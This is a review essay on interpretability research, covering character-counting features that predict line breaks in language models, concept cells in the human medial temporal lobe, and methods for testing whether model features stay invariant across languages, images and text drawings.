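The curve rises smoothly, although the feature's activation is constant at any one width. Plotting activation on a grid of count against width solves this problem, because a true count feature would be active at the same counts at every width. Gurnee and colleagues made a similar grid for the features that predict a line break, plotting the characters remaining against the length of the next word, and found that these features depend on both.

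The ten features in the main result don't have the rising shape in the table. A peak in the middle of the range is harder to produce by mixing widths, but it can still mask a dependence on width, as the three overlapping features show.

### Tokens, delimiters and the choice of features

Counts of characters, words and tokens rise together along a line. Tokens average a little over four characters, so a feature for "ten tokens since the line break" would also peak near 43 characters. The model probably does track characters, because its first attention heads multiply the number of tokens by a typical token length, then correct that estimate using the tokens' actual lengths. A direct test would compare lines with the same number of tokens but different numbers of characters.

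The label "characters since the last line break" is right for ordinary prose but may fail in text with other markers, because the starting point of the count is not completely fixed. Some of the heads that attend to the last line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the model no longer reliably predicted a line break. They also tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction, but a few, mainly code symbols and delimiters, badly disrupted the prediction.

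Gurnee and colleagues also chose the ten features for their smooth curves, so those curves were bound to look tidy. Circular selection matters less here than it did for the number units, because the curve of 150 averages, the substitution and the probes didn't use the selected features, and the probes showed the same widening. Features with irregular curves may still affect individual tokens, since reconstructing an average well doesn't guarantee reconstructing each token well.

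### Line breaks in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated much of the analysis on openly downloadable models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break where the text had one. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to read the character count and scored each probe by R², the share of the count's variance that the probe explains.

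| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Variance of averages in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across sizes | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The probe did about equally well on both Pythia models, but the larger model predicted far more line breaks, so a readable count isn't enough for a model to predict them well. Model size doesn't fully explain performance, since the largest GPT-2 did much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect differences in the training text.

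The percentages in the second column measure recall, so they don't count false alarms, which are a problem in this task. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* that Llama-3.1-8B's first predicted line break came too early 34% of the time.

Sinii and Balagansky found features with hill-shaped tuning curves in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with peaks spread over nearly the whole line. But they used only one line width, so a token 62 characters into the line is always about 88 characters from the limit. Their curves therefore can't show whether a feature that peaks at 62 tracks the characters already used or the characters remaining. The Haiku study used 28 widths, which largely avoids this problem, though not at the highest counts, because those occur only near the end of the widest lines.

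Todd and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its count. Removing the three main directions of the count curve made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. Training the model on correct line breaks reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6. Training it instead to bring the count curve closer to an ideal helix, with no reward for correct line breaks, reduced the error to 7.3.

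However, copying the cleaner helix from either trained model into the original one reduced the error only to 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from changes outside the helix. Counting may not have been the original model's main problem, because its error averaged 32.9 characters when there were only one to three earlier lines. So few lines provide little evidence of the line width, however accurate the count is.

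In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on line breaks at one fixed width. The count curve appeared during a sudden change in training, at about the time the model began to break lines accurately. This is some evidence that the curve is learned, though a comparison with an untrained network would test this more directly.

### Countdowns and other ordered quantities

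Some models may compute something broader than "characters remaining in the line". In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 tracked the distance to the end, one mostly early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end. When the prompt contained several random strings of equal length, the same heads matched the current position to the length of the earlier strings, and their curves were aligned much as they are in Haiku.

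Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled their output at the end of a sentence of set length. They found such places at the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. They picked these examples by hand, so the search doesn't measure the precision of the label "countdown". The examples still show that a stimulus set of only wrapped prose would have missed most of what these heads respond to.

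Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, using four other ordered quantities: bracket nesting depth, Python indentation level, the position of a cell in a table, and the number of digits in a number. Their dictionaries covered only the Gemma models. For each quantity, they took the 20 features whose averages varied most and called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its mean. In the smaller Gemma model, 15 of the 20 features were selective for bracket depth and 7 for indentation. Twelve were selective for digit count, but their curves were erratic and none rose or fell steadily.

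These counts aren't comparable across tasks. If a feature is equally active at m of n values and inactive at the rest, its peak is n/m times its mean across all n values. Such a feature can pass while active at three of 11 bracket depths, but at only one of six indentation levels.

The bracket result, which Bassi and Tomar present as the clearest case of place-cell tiling, is also weaker than it seems. One direction held over 90% of the variance among the averages, but a single distant point can produce such a figure. In the smaller Gemma model, the average for depth 0 was far from the rest, and those for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction. The three example curves show a detector for depth 0, a steady rise and a peak at the greatest depth, so none peaks at an intermediate depth. Probes for depth were right 53% to 57% of the time on new text, well above the 9% expected by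 chance but far below their 99% on the training text.

Bassi and Tomar also swapped the three main directions between tokens with different values. This greatly reduced the accuracy of their probes, while swapping random directions generally had little effect. The result is close to guaranteed, since a probe has to rely on the directions that separate the averages. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the models' output depends on those directions. The substitution in Haiku tested that dependence.

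### Why automated descriptions miss position features

Sinii and Balagansky found that automated interpretation often gave their position features plausible descriptions that missed the features' role in counting. The active tokens in the example passages may have nothing in common except their distance from a line break. That distance isn't visible in the words, and the line break may lie outside the passage.

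People have the same difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues at first found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and couldn't tell them apart by reading examples. The differences became clear only when they measured the features' activity on text with known line widths and character counts. They also found features that are active after a line break and depend on how much room was left on the previous line. These help the model predict the next word, because a word short enough to fit in that room would have gone on the previous line. Someone reading the examples that activate these features most strongly would probably label them all "newline".

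## Concept cells in the human brain

Like the position features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, some neurons in the human brain respond to inputs that look quite different, such as a photograph and a line of text, but here the connection is clear because both refer to the same person. Neuroscientists call these neurons concept cells. The most famous one responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The recordings don't show that it stands for her alone, though people often describe it that way.

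### Finding the cells

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in patients whose epilepsy doesn't respond to drugs, to find where the seizures start. The electrodes often reach the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is essential for memory. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients in 21 sessions. Medical needs alone determined where the electrodes went.

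In a morning screening session, the patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers then worked out which pictures had made a cell respond. In a testing session later the same day, the patient saw three to eight views of each person or thing in those pictures, mixed with other pictures. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to report whether it contained a face.

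A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median spike count over the six presentations was at least two and exceeded the average count before the pictures appeared by more than five standard deviations. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. Only 343 of the 993 were single neurons, and the rest were mixtures of nearby neurons that the electrode could not separate.

The Aniston unit, in the hippocampus, fired about five spikes for each picture of Aniston and almost none for most other pictures. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry". It did not respond to pictures of other people dressed as Catwoman. Shared visual properties could not easily explain these responses.

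### The ROC test for invariance

To test invariance, Quian Quiroga and colleagues used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how well a unit's response separates one class of input from everything else. Suppose three pictures of a person evoke 9, 6 and 2 spikes, and five other pictures evoke 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Lowering the threshold for a response step by step gives:

| Threshold | Pictures of the person above it | Other pictures above it |
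|---|---|---|
| 5 spikes | 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 3 spikes | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| 1.5 spikes | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| No threshold | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |

The curve plots recall (the second column) against the false-alarm rate (the third). The area under it is 0.93, which is the chance that a random picture of the person evokes more spikes than a random other picture (14 of the 15 possible pairs). An area of 0.5 means that the unit doesn't distinguish the person, and 1 means that the picture of the person evokes more spikes in every pair. The area depends only on the order of the responses, so a constant baseline doesn't affect it.

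For each responsive unit, the researchers compared the area for the person with the areas for 99 sets of randomly chosen pictures of the same size as the person's set. They called the unit invariant if the area for the person was larger than all 99. Fifty-one units met this criterion: 38 for people, six for landmarks, five for animals and two for foods.

This test is slightly too easy to pass, because the hits include the picture whose response prompted the test. But a unit that responded strongly to one of seven pictures and only averagely to the other six would have an area of about 0.57. The 51 units had areas between 0.76 and 1.00, with a median of 0.94, so most of them must have responded to several views.

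The Aniston unit's area under the ROC curve was 1.00, so on these 87 pictures it met the localist criterion that no hidden unit in AlexNet met. The comparison is unfair to AlexNet, whose units were tested on more than 700,000 photographs. With only 80 other pictures, a unit with a false-alarm rate of 1% has a 45% chance of producing no false alarms.

The area also depends on which pictures belong to the class. The Aniston unit did not respond to pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt, and the analysis counted these among the "other" pictures. The lack of response therefore raised the area, although it would count as a miss if the class were all pictures of Jennifer Aniston. If there had been three such pictures with average responses, moving them into the class would have lowered the area to about 0.85.

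In another case, one unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and the patient had identified both as the Sydney Opera. The researchers reasonably counted the two as one landmark, because the unit's response should depend on what the patient thinks a picture shows.

### Written and spoken names

Names are a harder test of invariance than new photographs. Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed written names in 18 of the 21 testing sessions, but only eight of the 132 responsive units responded selectively to both a person and that person's name, so the Halle Berry unit is an extreme case.

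The group added sound in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), using three pictures of each person or object, the written name, and the name spoken by a computer. One hippocampal neuron responded to all of these for the television host Oprah Winfrey, according to *An extension of the localist representation theory*. It also responded, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A neuron in the entorhinal cortex, which passes information to the hippocampus, responded only to Saddam Hussein's pictures and name.

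The 2009 study found that invariance across pictures, text and sound increased along the pathway through the medial temporal lobe. Such responses could form within a day or two. One neuron responded to four of the researchers, who had been working with the patient at the hospital.

Several cells responded to more than one thing. National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam* lists one that responded to Luke Skywalker and Yoda, another to snakes and spiders, and a third to the Sydney Opera House, the World Trade Center, the White House and the Baha'i Temple. The Aniston neuron later responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

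### Why "one cell, one person" does not follow

A cell that responds to many things will usually seem to respond to only one if the experimenter shows few of them. Suppose a cell responds to a share *a* of all the concepts a person knows, and the experimenter shows *n* of them at random. The chance that it responds to none is (1 − a)ⁿ, and the chance that it responds to exactly one is na(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹. With 100 concepts:

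| Share of concepts the cell responds to | Number out of 20,000 | Responds to none | Responds to exactly one | Responds to two or more | "Exactly one" among cells that respond at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 77% |
| 1% | 200 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 58% |
| 3% | 600 | 5% | 15% | 81% | 15% |

In the second row, every cell responds to 100 different things, yet more than three quarters of the cells that respond during the test look perfectly selective. Showing more views of the preferred person doesn't correct this, because it tests invariance without adding any other concepts.

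The same formula gives an upper limit on how many concepts a cell responds to. A cell that is silent for 99 other concepts drawn at random could still respond to as many as 3% of all concepts, or 600 of 20,000, because a cell with that response rate would stay silent for all 99 about 5% of the time. To be 95% sure that the cell responds to no other concept, an experimenter would have to show 95% of the 20,000. At six one-second presentations each, this would take about 32 hours without a break, while a session with a patient lasts about 30 minutes.

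Quian Quiroga and colleagues said in 2005 that they did not mean to imply that single neurons code for single things. One of their reasons was that they had easily found pictures that made neurons respond. If a neuron represented only one thing out of tens of thousands, it would almost never respond to any of the hundred or so tested.

### Estimating how many things a cell responds to

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used this reasoning to estimate sparseness, *a*, which they defined as the share of stimuli that activate a unit. They used 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. A lower value of *a* means a more selective unit, and its counterpart in language models is feature density.

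They first treated every value of *a* as equally likely. If a cell responds to k of n stimuli, the probability of each value becomes proportional to aᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For example, one response to 100 pictures makes 1% the most likely value but leaves a wide range of other values plausible. For a whole session, they counted how many units responded and how many pictures evoked a response, so the estimate also accounts for the silent units.

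The best estimate of sparseness, averaged over sessions, was 0.54%. A looser criterion of three standard deviations gave 1.2%. Waydo and colleagues concluded that the true value most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, so a cell with a sparseness of 0.54% would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, so each kind of object would activate around five million of them.

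The number of units that responded supports the conclusion that these cells respond to more than one concept. If each unit responded to only one thing out of 20,000, 88 pictures would activate about six of the 1,425 units, but about 270 responded. Pictures of celebrities and relatives may activate more cells than most things do, and some units combine several neurons, but these effects would have to raise the number more than fortyfold to explain the difference.

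The estimate of 50 to 150 is much less certain. Waydo and colleagues regard their sparseness value as an upper bound, because electrodes miss cells that never fire and the pictures showed familiar things. They also assumed that all cells have the same sparseness, which may not hold, given their own data. At a sparseness of 0.54%, a typical session should have had about 16 responsive units, but the average was eight, and these units each responded to more pictures than the model predicts.

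Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested the assumption on later recordings in which patients saw about 97 different people and things. They compared the number of units with zero, one, two or more responses with what a single sparseness would produce, and the fit was extremely poor. Two groups of cells gave a good fit in the hippocampus, though a worse one in some neighbouring areas. The first three columns below give their result, and the other two follow from it:

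| Hippocampal group | Share of cells | Share of concepts each responds to | Chance of responding to at least one of 97 | Share of all responsive cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More responsive | 7% | 2.6% | 92% | 43% |
| Almost silent | 93% | 0.1% | 9% | 57% |

Out of the same 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a cell in the smaller group would respond to 260 to 780 and a cell in the larger group to 10 to 30. The average sparseness of 0.28% is within the range that Waydo and colleagues gave, but it describes neither group well. A report on responsive cells also greatly overrepresents the smaller group. When Magyar and Collins allowed for units that mix two neurons, the difference between the groups grew, and the almost silent cells in the larger group responded to about 0.06% of concepts.

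They warn against treating the groups as two fixed types of cell. A cell that is almost silent for famous people might respond often to music, so its sparseness applies only to the kind of stimulus tested.

### The grandmother-cell dispute

Much of the disagreement about "grandmother cells", neurons that each represent a single person or thing, is over how to define the hypothesis. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, defends a version limited to familiar categories, such as a well-known person, object or word. In this version, a cell responds most strongly to its own category and may respond more weakly to similar ones. The brain identifies the category when the cell's firing passes a threshold. Bowers objects that critics keep refuting a different theory, in which every possible face or scene needs its own neuron.

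Under this version, a neuron that responds weakly to Lisa Kudrow can still be an Aniston cell. Bowers distinguishes what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. For example, in a model of reading with one unit per word, the input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue", but that unit still codes only for "blue".

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, reply that such distinctions are hard to apply to real recordings. They argue that grandmother cells and widely distributed codes lie on one continuum, so it makes more sense to measure sparseness than to sort cells into types. They also expect codes to be distributed in early sensory areas and sparser and more invariant in higher ones.

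In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland object that "codes for" needs a definition. They suggest that Bowers uses it to mean where the system stores its knowledge. In the reading model, removing the unit for "time" makes the model stop treating "time" as a word, which recordings of the unit's activity could not establish. They also ask what counts as one thing. People recognise a piece of toast they have never seen, so a toast cell would have to cover a class. But there are many kinds of toast, and any choice of classes ignores distinctions that sometimes matter.

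Bowers is right that a cell can respond to a second person and still code for only one, but his version of the hypothesis is very hard to test with recordings alone. A researcher can always attribute a weak second response to similarity between the two people, and can take a strong one as evidence that the cell codes for a broader category, such as the blonde actresses in *Friends*. The hypothesis becomes testable only if the researcher names the category and the response threshold before looking at new stimuli. The distinction between responding and coding is easier to study in an artificial network, where researchers can remove the unit.

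### Context, words and smells

Recent recordings have tested invariance to context as well as to the form of a stimulus. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, asked whether a cell's response to a person depends on the story in which the person appears. In each session, patients learned four short stories, usually two about each of two people, and then retold them from memory. In one story, the narrator met Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas.

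Of 737 units in nine patients, 33 distinguished the two people (or, in five cases, two places) while the patient was learning the stories. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories. The researchers could record 22 of the 33 during retelling, and none of those units' responses depended on the story. A decoder that used all the units in a session identified the person 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time. Guessing would give 50% for each.

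Rey and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is negligible and so avoids the mistake made with the number units. The responses to the two stories were equivalent in at least 95% of cases. This is good evidence of invariance to context, at least for short stories that patients had just learned. It doesn't explain why the Aniston cell did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt.

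Magyar and Collins had suggested that the Aniston cell might represent a memory of a television episode that her picture brings to mind. The new results don't rule this out, since two new stories about a person could both bring back the same earlier memory.

Strong responses to a person also seem to vary little between pictures. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) presented three pictures of a person, the written name and the spoken name 30 times each. They could not tell from a neuron's firing which picture the patient was seeing, and they describe the code as binary. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, by contrast, had weaker activations on different subjects from its stronger ones.

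Neurons outside the medial temporal lobe also respond selectively to meaning. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* reports neurons in the prefrontal cortex that responded to particular areas of meaning as people listened to speech. A decoder could identify a word's area of meaning from their combined activity, even in a story it had not been trained on. These cells had broader preferences than a concept cell that responds to one person, so the result mainly supports a code spread over many neurons.

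*Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the amygdala that responded to the smell of banana, a picture of a banana and the written word "banana". Another neuron, in a smell-processing area, responded to liquorice in all three forms but also to the smell of anise. Anise is an ingredient of liquorice sweets and smells similar, so this neuron's response to both could reflect either the association between them or their similar smell.

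### Visual features or concepts

Some apparent concept cells may be responding to visual features instead. According to *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, certain neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus respond to whatever falls within one region of a space of visual features. If only one person in the stimulus set has a face in that region, the neuron will look like a concept cell for that person. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* extends the idea by building the space from recordings in the visual cortex, aiming to explain how visual features become concepts.

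Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, reject this explanation. They criticise a study of faces that showed each picture once and counted anything two standard deviations above baseline as a response. If the noise is normally distributed, that criterion produces about two false responses per 100 pictures. But random false responses shouldn't cluster in one region, so the criticism depends on their further point that the reported regions look arbitrary and convoluted. They also consider the responses, which came after about 438 milliseconds, too late for visual perception.

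Arruda and Quian Quiroga's counterexample is a neuron that responded to the actor Mr. T, in pictures and in writing, and also to Dolph Lundgren. Both played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but the neuron did not respond to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. Neither visual likeness nor the category "actors in *Rocky*" explains this pattern well. They attribute it to associations from the patient's own experience, which is plausible, but almost any pair could be explained this way after the fact.

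A written name is the clearest way to separate the two accounts, because it has none of the person's visual features. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which (27%) also responded to the matching written name. Visual features alone can't explain those 86. They could explain the other 228, although a cell might also not have responded to the name because text evokes a weaker response. Each account may therefore be right about different cells, and a cell's response to a single photograph can't show which one applies.

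### Designing a test for a model feature

A model tester should also keep screening separate from testing, because they serve different purposes. Passages from a broad search can suggest a label, which the tester should then check on new passages that vary the presentation as widely as the label allows. For a feature named after a person, these could include the full name, a nickname, a description that never gives the name, and a pronoun that refers to the person. The tester should report recall separately for each form. It is also worth asking the model who the passage is about, for the same reason that the researchers asked the patient about the Baha'i Temple.

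The test also needs near misses, as with the bridge feature. Kudrow, Lundgren and anise were all near misses for the preferred stimulus. A near miss can be similar in kind (another actress of the same age), linked by experience (a co-star) or similar on the surface (someone else with the same first name). A feature may respond to one type and not the others, which helps the tester correct its label. The tester should also decide beforehand whether a passage about Aniston and Pitt together counts as a passage about Aniston.

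If a feature doesn't activate on passages about n randomly chosen subjects, it may still respond to up to about 3/n of all subjects. With 1,000 subjects, that limit is 0.3%, or 3,000 subjects if the model can represent a million. The limit applies only to the population from which the tester drew the subjects, so testing 1,000 celebrities gives little evidence about whether the feature responds to legal terms or chemistry.

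A model tester, unlike a physiologist, can also search ordinary text for activations without guessing the subjects in advance. If a feature never activates on text that doesn't fit its label in a random sample of 10 million tokens, such activations probably occur fewer than 0.3 times per million tokens. A subject rarer than that could still activate the feature every time it occurs, so the tester has to write passages about rare subjects that matter, such as a particular kind of attack.

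## Testing features across languages, images and drawings

Many features in Anthropic's models respond to the same thing in several languages, and some also respond to pictures of it. These responses resemble those of the brain's concept cells, but a few striking examples don't show how reliably a feature still responds when the form changes. Measuring that requires a score and an estimate of the response expected by chance.

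### A score for invariance

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, proposed a score for vision networks. They calculated it for each unit in four steps:

1. Set a threshold that the unit's response exceeds on a small share G of random inputs, ideally 1%. The unit "fires" when its response is above the threshold.
2. Find the inputs that activate the unit most.
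3. Transform those inputs, for example by rotating or shifting them, and count the share L on which the unit still fires.
4. Divide L by G.

Suppose a unit in a language model fires on 100 of 10,000 random passages, so G is 1%. We translate the 20 passages that activate it most strongly into five languages, and it fires on 60 of the 100 translations, so L is 60%. The score is L/G, which is 60. A unit that is always on scores 1, because L and G are both 100%. A unit that fires at random also scores about 1.

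Fixing G at 1% limits the score to 100 and makes units comparable. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks, the second layer scored 95 for shifted stripes but 23 for movement in natural video and 19 for objects turning in depth. Simple artificial inputs can make units look far more invariant than natural inputs do, although the tests also changed the inputs by different amounts.

Sparse autoencoder features don't fit this scheme. Most are active on far less than 1% of tokens and exactly zero on the rest, so no threshold gives a G of 1%. With a threshold of zero, G is the feature's density. With any threshold below zero, G jumps to 100%. If we keep the threshold at zero, the highest possible score is 1/G, which is enormous for a rare feature:

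| Share of random tokens that activate the feature (G) | Share of translations that activate it (L) | L/G |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 5,000 |
| 0.0001% | 5% | 50,000 |

The feature in the last row fails on 95% of translations but scores over 500 times as high as the one in the first row. Its score is also very imprecise. If a feature is active on three tokens in a sample of a million, its true rate could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8 per million, a fourteenfold range.

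It is better to report L and G separately and to count both the same way. A feature active on 0.1% of tokens, scattered at random, is active somewhere in about 10% of 100-token passages. Dividing the share of translated *passages* by the share of random *tokens* would therefore inflate its score almost a hundredfold. For a translation test, the most useful G comes from unrelated passages matched in length and style, such as French texts on other subjects.

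### What replaces viewpoint in text

Text doesn't vary on a scale the way an object can rotate by 10 or 20 degrees. The closest equivalents to a change of viewpoint are changes in punctuation, wording, language, script, format, surrounding text and medium. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested testing whether text features are invariant to the author.

The label determines which of these changes a feature should survive:

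| Label | Should survive | Should not survive |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | Translation, or a description that omits the name | Replacing it with another bridge |
| Arabic script | A change of topic, or from Arabic to Urdu | Spelling the same words in Latin letters |
| Error in code | Rewriting the faulty program in another programming language | Correcting the error |
| Agreement between subject and verb | A different subject and verb | Translation into a language whose verbs don't change with the subject |

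The last row has some experimental support. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined 29 languages and five model families, and found that models partly reuse the same attention heads for agreement across languages. Reuse was greater between languages whose verbs visibly change with the subject. If an agreement feature does not activate in a language without such changes, this is not evidence against its label.

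### Photographs, drawings and written words in CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions. Its image side can respond to writing only when the writing appears in a picture. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in the image side that respond to the same subject in several forms. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". By comparison, a face neuron in the older InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

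Goh and colleagues examined a "Donald Trump" neuron more closely, using about 650 images from across its range of activation. A person sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. At the highest activations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. Images of his associates, such as Mike Pence, activated it more weakly.

The researchers note that this measures precision but not recall, so they also searched the web for photographs of 11 named people speaking at a microphone and measured the neuron's response to each person. But they kept only clear photographs of faces, so this test doesn't measure how often the neuron fails to respond to drawings or written names.

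CLIP, whose training data OpenAI had filtered to English, showed limited invariance to language. A "positivity" neuron responded to pictures of the words "thank you", "merci", "danke" and "gracias". But Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing activated only neurons for the corresponding regions. A test limited to western European languages would have missed this weakness.

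A neuron can also respond to several forms because it does not distinguish between different things. One neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. It might pass a test that used photographs of Philadelphia and the city's written name, but it would fail if the test included the Philippines.

CLIP was easy to fool because it responds to writing in images. When Goh and colleagues placed the word "pizza" over a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP classified it as a pizza. Adding the word "trash" to 1,000 photographs changed the classification to "waste container" in 95% of cases, although the writing altered less than 8% of the pixels. Adding dollar signs changed the classification to "piggy bank" in 36% of cases. OpenAI linked the dollar-sign attack to a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$".

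The finance neuron responded appropriately to the dollar signs, which do relate to finance. The error was treating its activity as evidence that the picture contained a piggy bank. A language-model feature that responds to weapons in any form would cause the same problem in a monitor for dangerous requests, because it would also respond to a news report about weapons.

### The bridge feature in six languages

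Templeton and colleagues tested whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to its subject in other languages, which precision alone could not show. They took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In all six, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

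Shared tokens are unlikely to explain why the feature responds across these languages. The Japanese, Korean and Greek sentences spell the English name phonetically in their own scripts, but the Russian one translates it as "golden gates". So the feature must respond to more than the spelling or pronunciation of the name.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to photographs of the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet can process images, but Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only on text, so the training could not have fitted the feature to pictures. The response is therefore good evidence that the model itself uses a similar direction for text about the bridge and pictures of it.

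The language test is a much weaker measure of recall. Even if the six sentences were a random sample, six successes would be compatible with a recall as low as 61%. All six are also encyclopedia openings, which typically describe the bridge's type and location. The opening sentences of encyclopedia articles about other suspension bridges, in the same languages, would be a useful control. Templeton and colleagues call the test a basic check.

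### Overlap between translations

Researchers can compare all the features active on a text with those active on its translation, rather than following a single feature. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using paragraphs on many topics and their translations into French and Chinese. For each pair of versions, the researchers counted the features active somewhere in both and divided by the number active in at least one. As a baseline, they made the same calculation for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

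For example, if the English and French versions of a paragraph each activate 300 features and share 150, they activate 450 distinct features, and the overlap is 150/450, or 33%. If two unrelated paragraphs also activate 300 each but share 100, their overlap is 100/500, or 20%. Only the difference of 13 percentage points can come from the shared content.

Features in Haiku's middle layers were more often shared between languages than those in the first and last layers, which were mostly specific to one language. This pattern would be expected if the model converts words into more general concepts and then back into words. Haiku's features were also more general than those of a smaller model, especially for English and Chinese, which have no common alphabet. Anthropic concluded that Claude sometimes uses "a conceptual space that is shared between languages".

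The baseline has to match the length of the texts. Suppose every feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, independently of all the others. If q is the chance that a feature is active somewhere in a passage, the expected overlap between two unrelated passages is q/(2 − q):

| Length of each passage | Chance that a feature is active somewhere | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1% | 0.5% |
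| 100 tokens | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 tokens | 63% | 46% |

When Jermyn and Gurnee returned to the measure in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for September 2025, they found that overlap rises with length. They suspected that the cause was either stray activations and features for position in the text, or a fuller understanding of the text as the model processes more of it. To separate the two explanations, they compared single sentences at the start of a paragraph with those at the end, since these are about equally long.

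The last sentences overlapped more than the first in English and French versions of the same paragraph, but less in unrelated paragraphs. Stray activations or position features should have affected both comparisons in the same way, so the opposite results favor the second explanation. Jermyn and Gurnee call this finding preliminary.

A feature can be active in several languages without having the same effect in each. Anthropic's researchers also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the parts of the computation that appeared to be multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had an important influence on the answer in all three. Interventions gave better evidence of a shared function. When the researchers replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, Haiku produced a synonym in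 whichever language the prompt used, though they had to set the synonym features to about six times their normal strength.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the antonym test on the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with six adjectives in nine languages. Neurons that distinguished the adjectives were in the early and middle layers, while those that distinguished the languages were most common in the final layers. The pattern is therefore not limited to Claude or to learned dictionaries, though 54 antonym questions cover little of what a model does.

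Some ways of assigning features to languages make it almost impossible for two languages to share a feature. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) assigns a feature to a language if it is active on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. Two languages can share a feature only if each supplies exactly half of those sequences. A low overlap between two languages' features therefore doesn't show how much the languages share, because the definition excludes almost all shared features.

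### Eyes and mouths in drawings made of text

A language model can also receive pictures as text. ASCII art builds them from keyboard characters, and SVG code describes them as circles, lines and other shapes. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, October 2025) tested both formats after removing any comments that named parts of the picture. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found a feature that was active on the eyes of an ASCII face, the circles that formed the eyes in an SVG face, and descriptions of eyes in several languages.

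The feature's activation depended on context. The character "@" activated it when the lines above had begun to form a head, but not on its own. In the SVG drawing, the eyes activated it only if the circle for the face came first. The feature is therefore unlikely to be a simple character detector.

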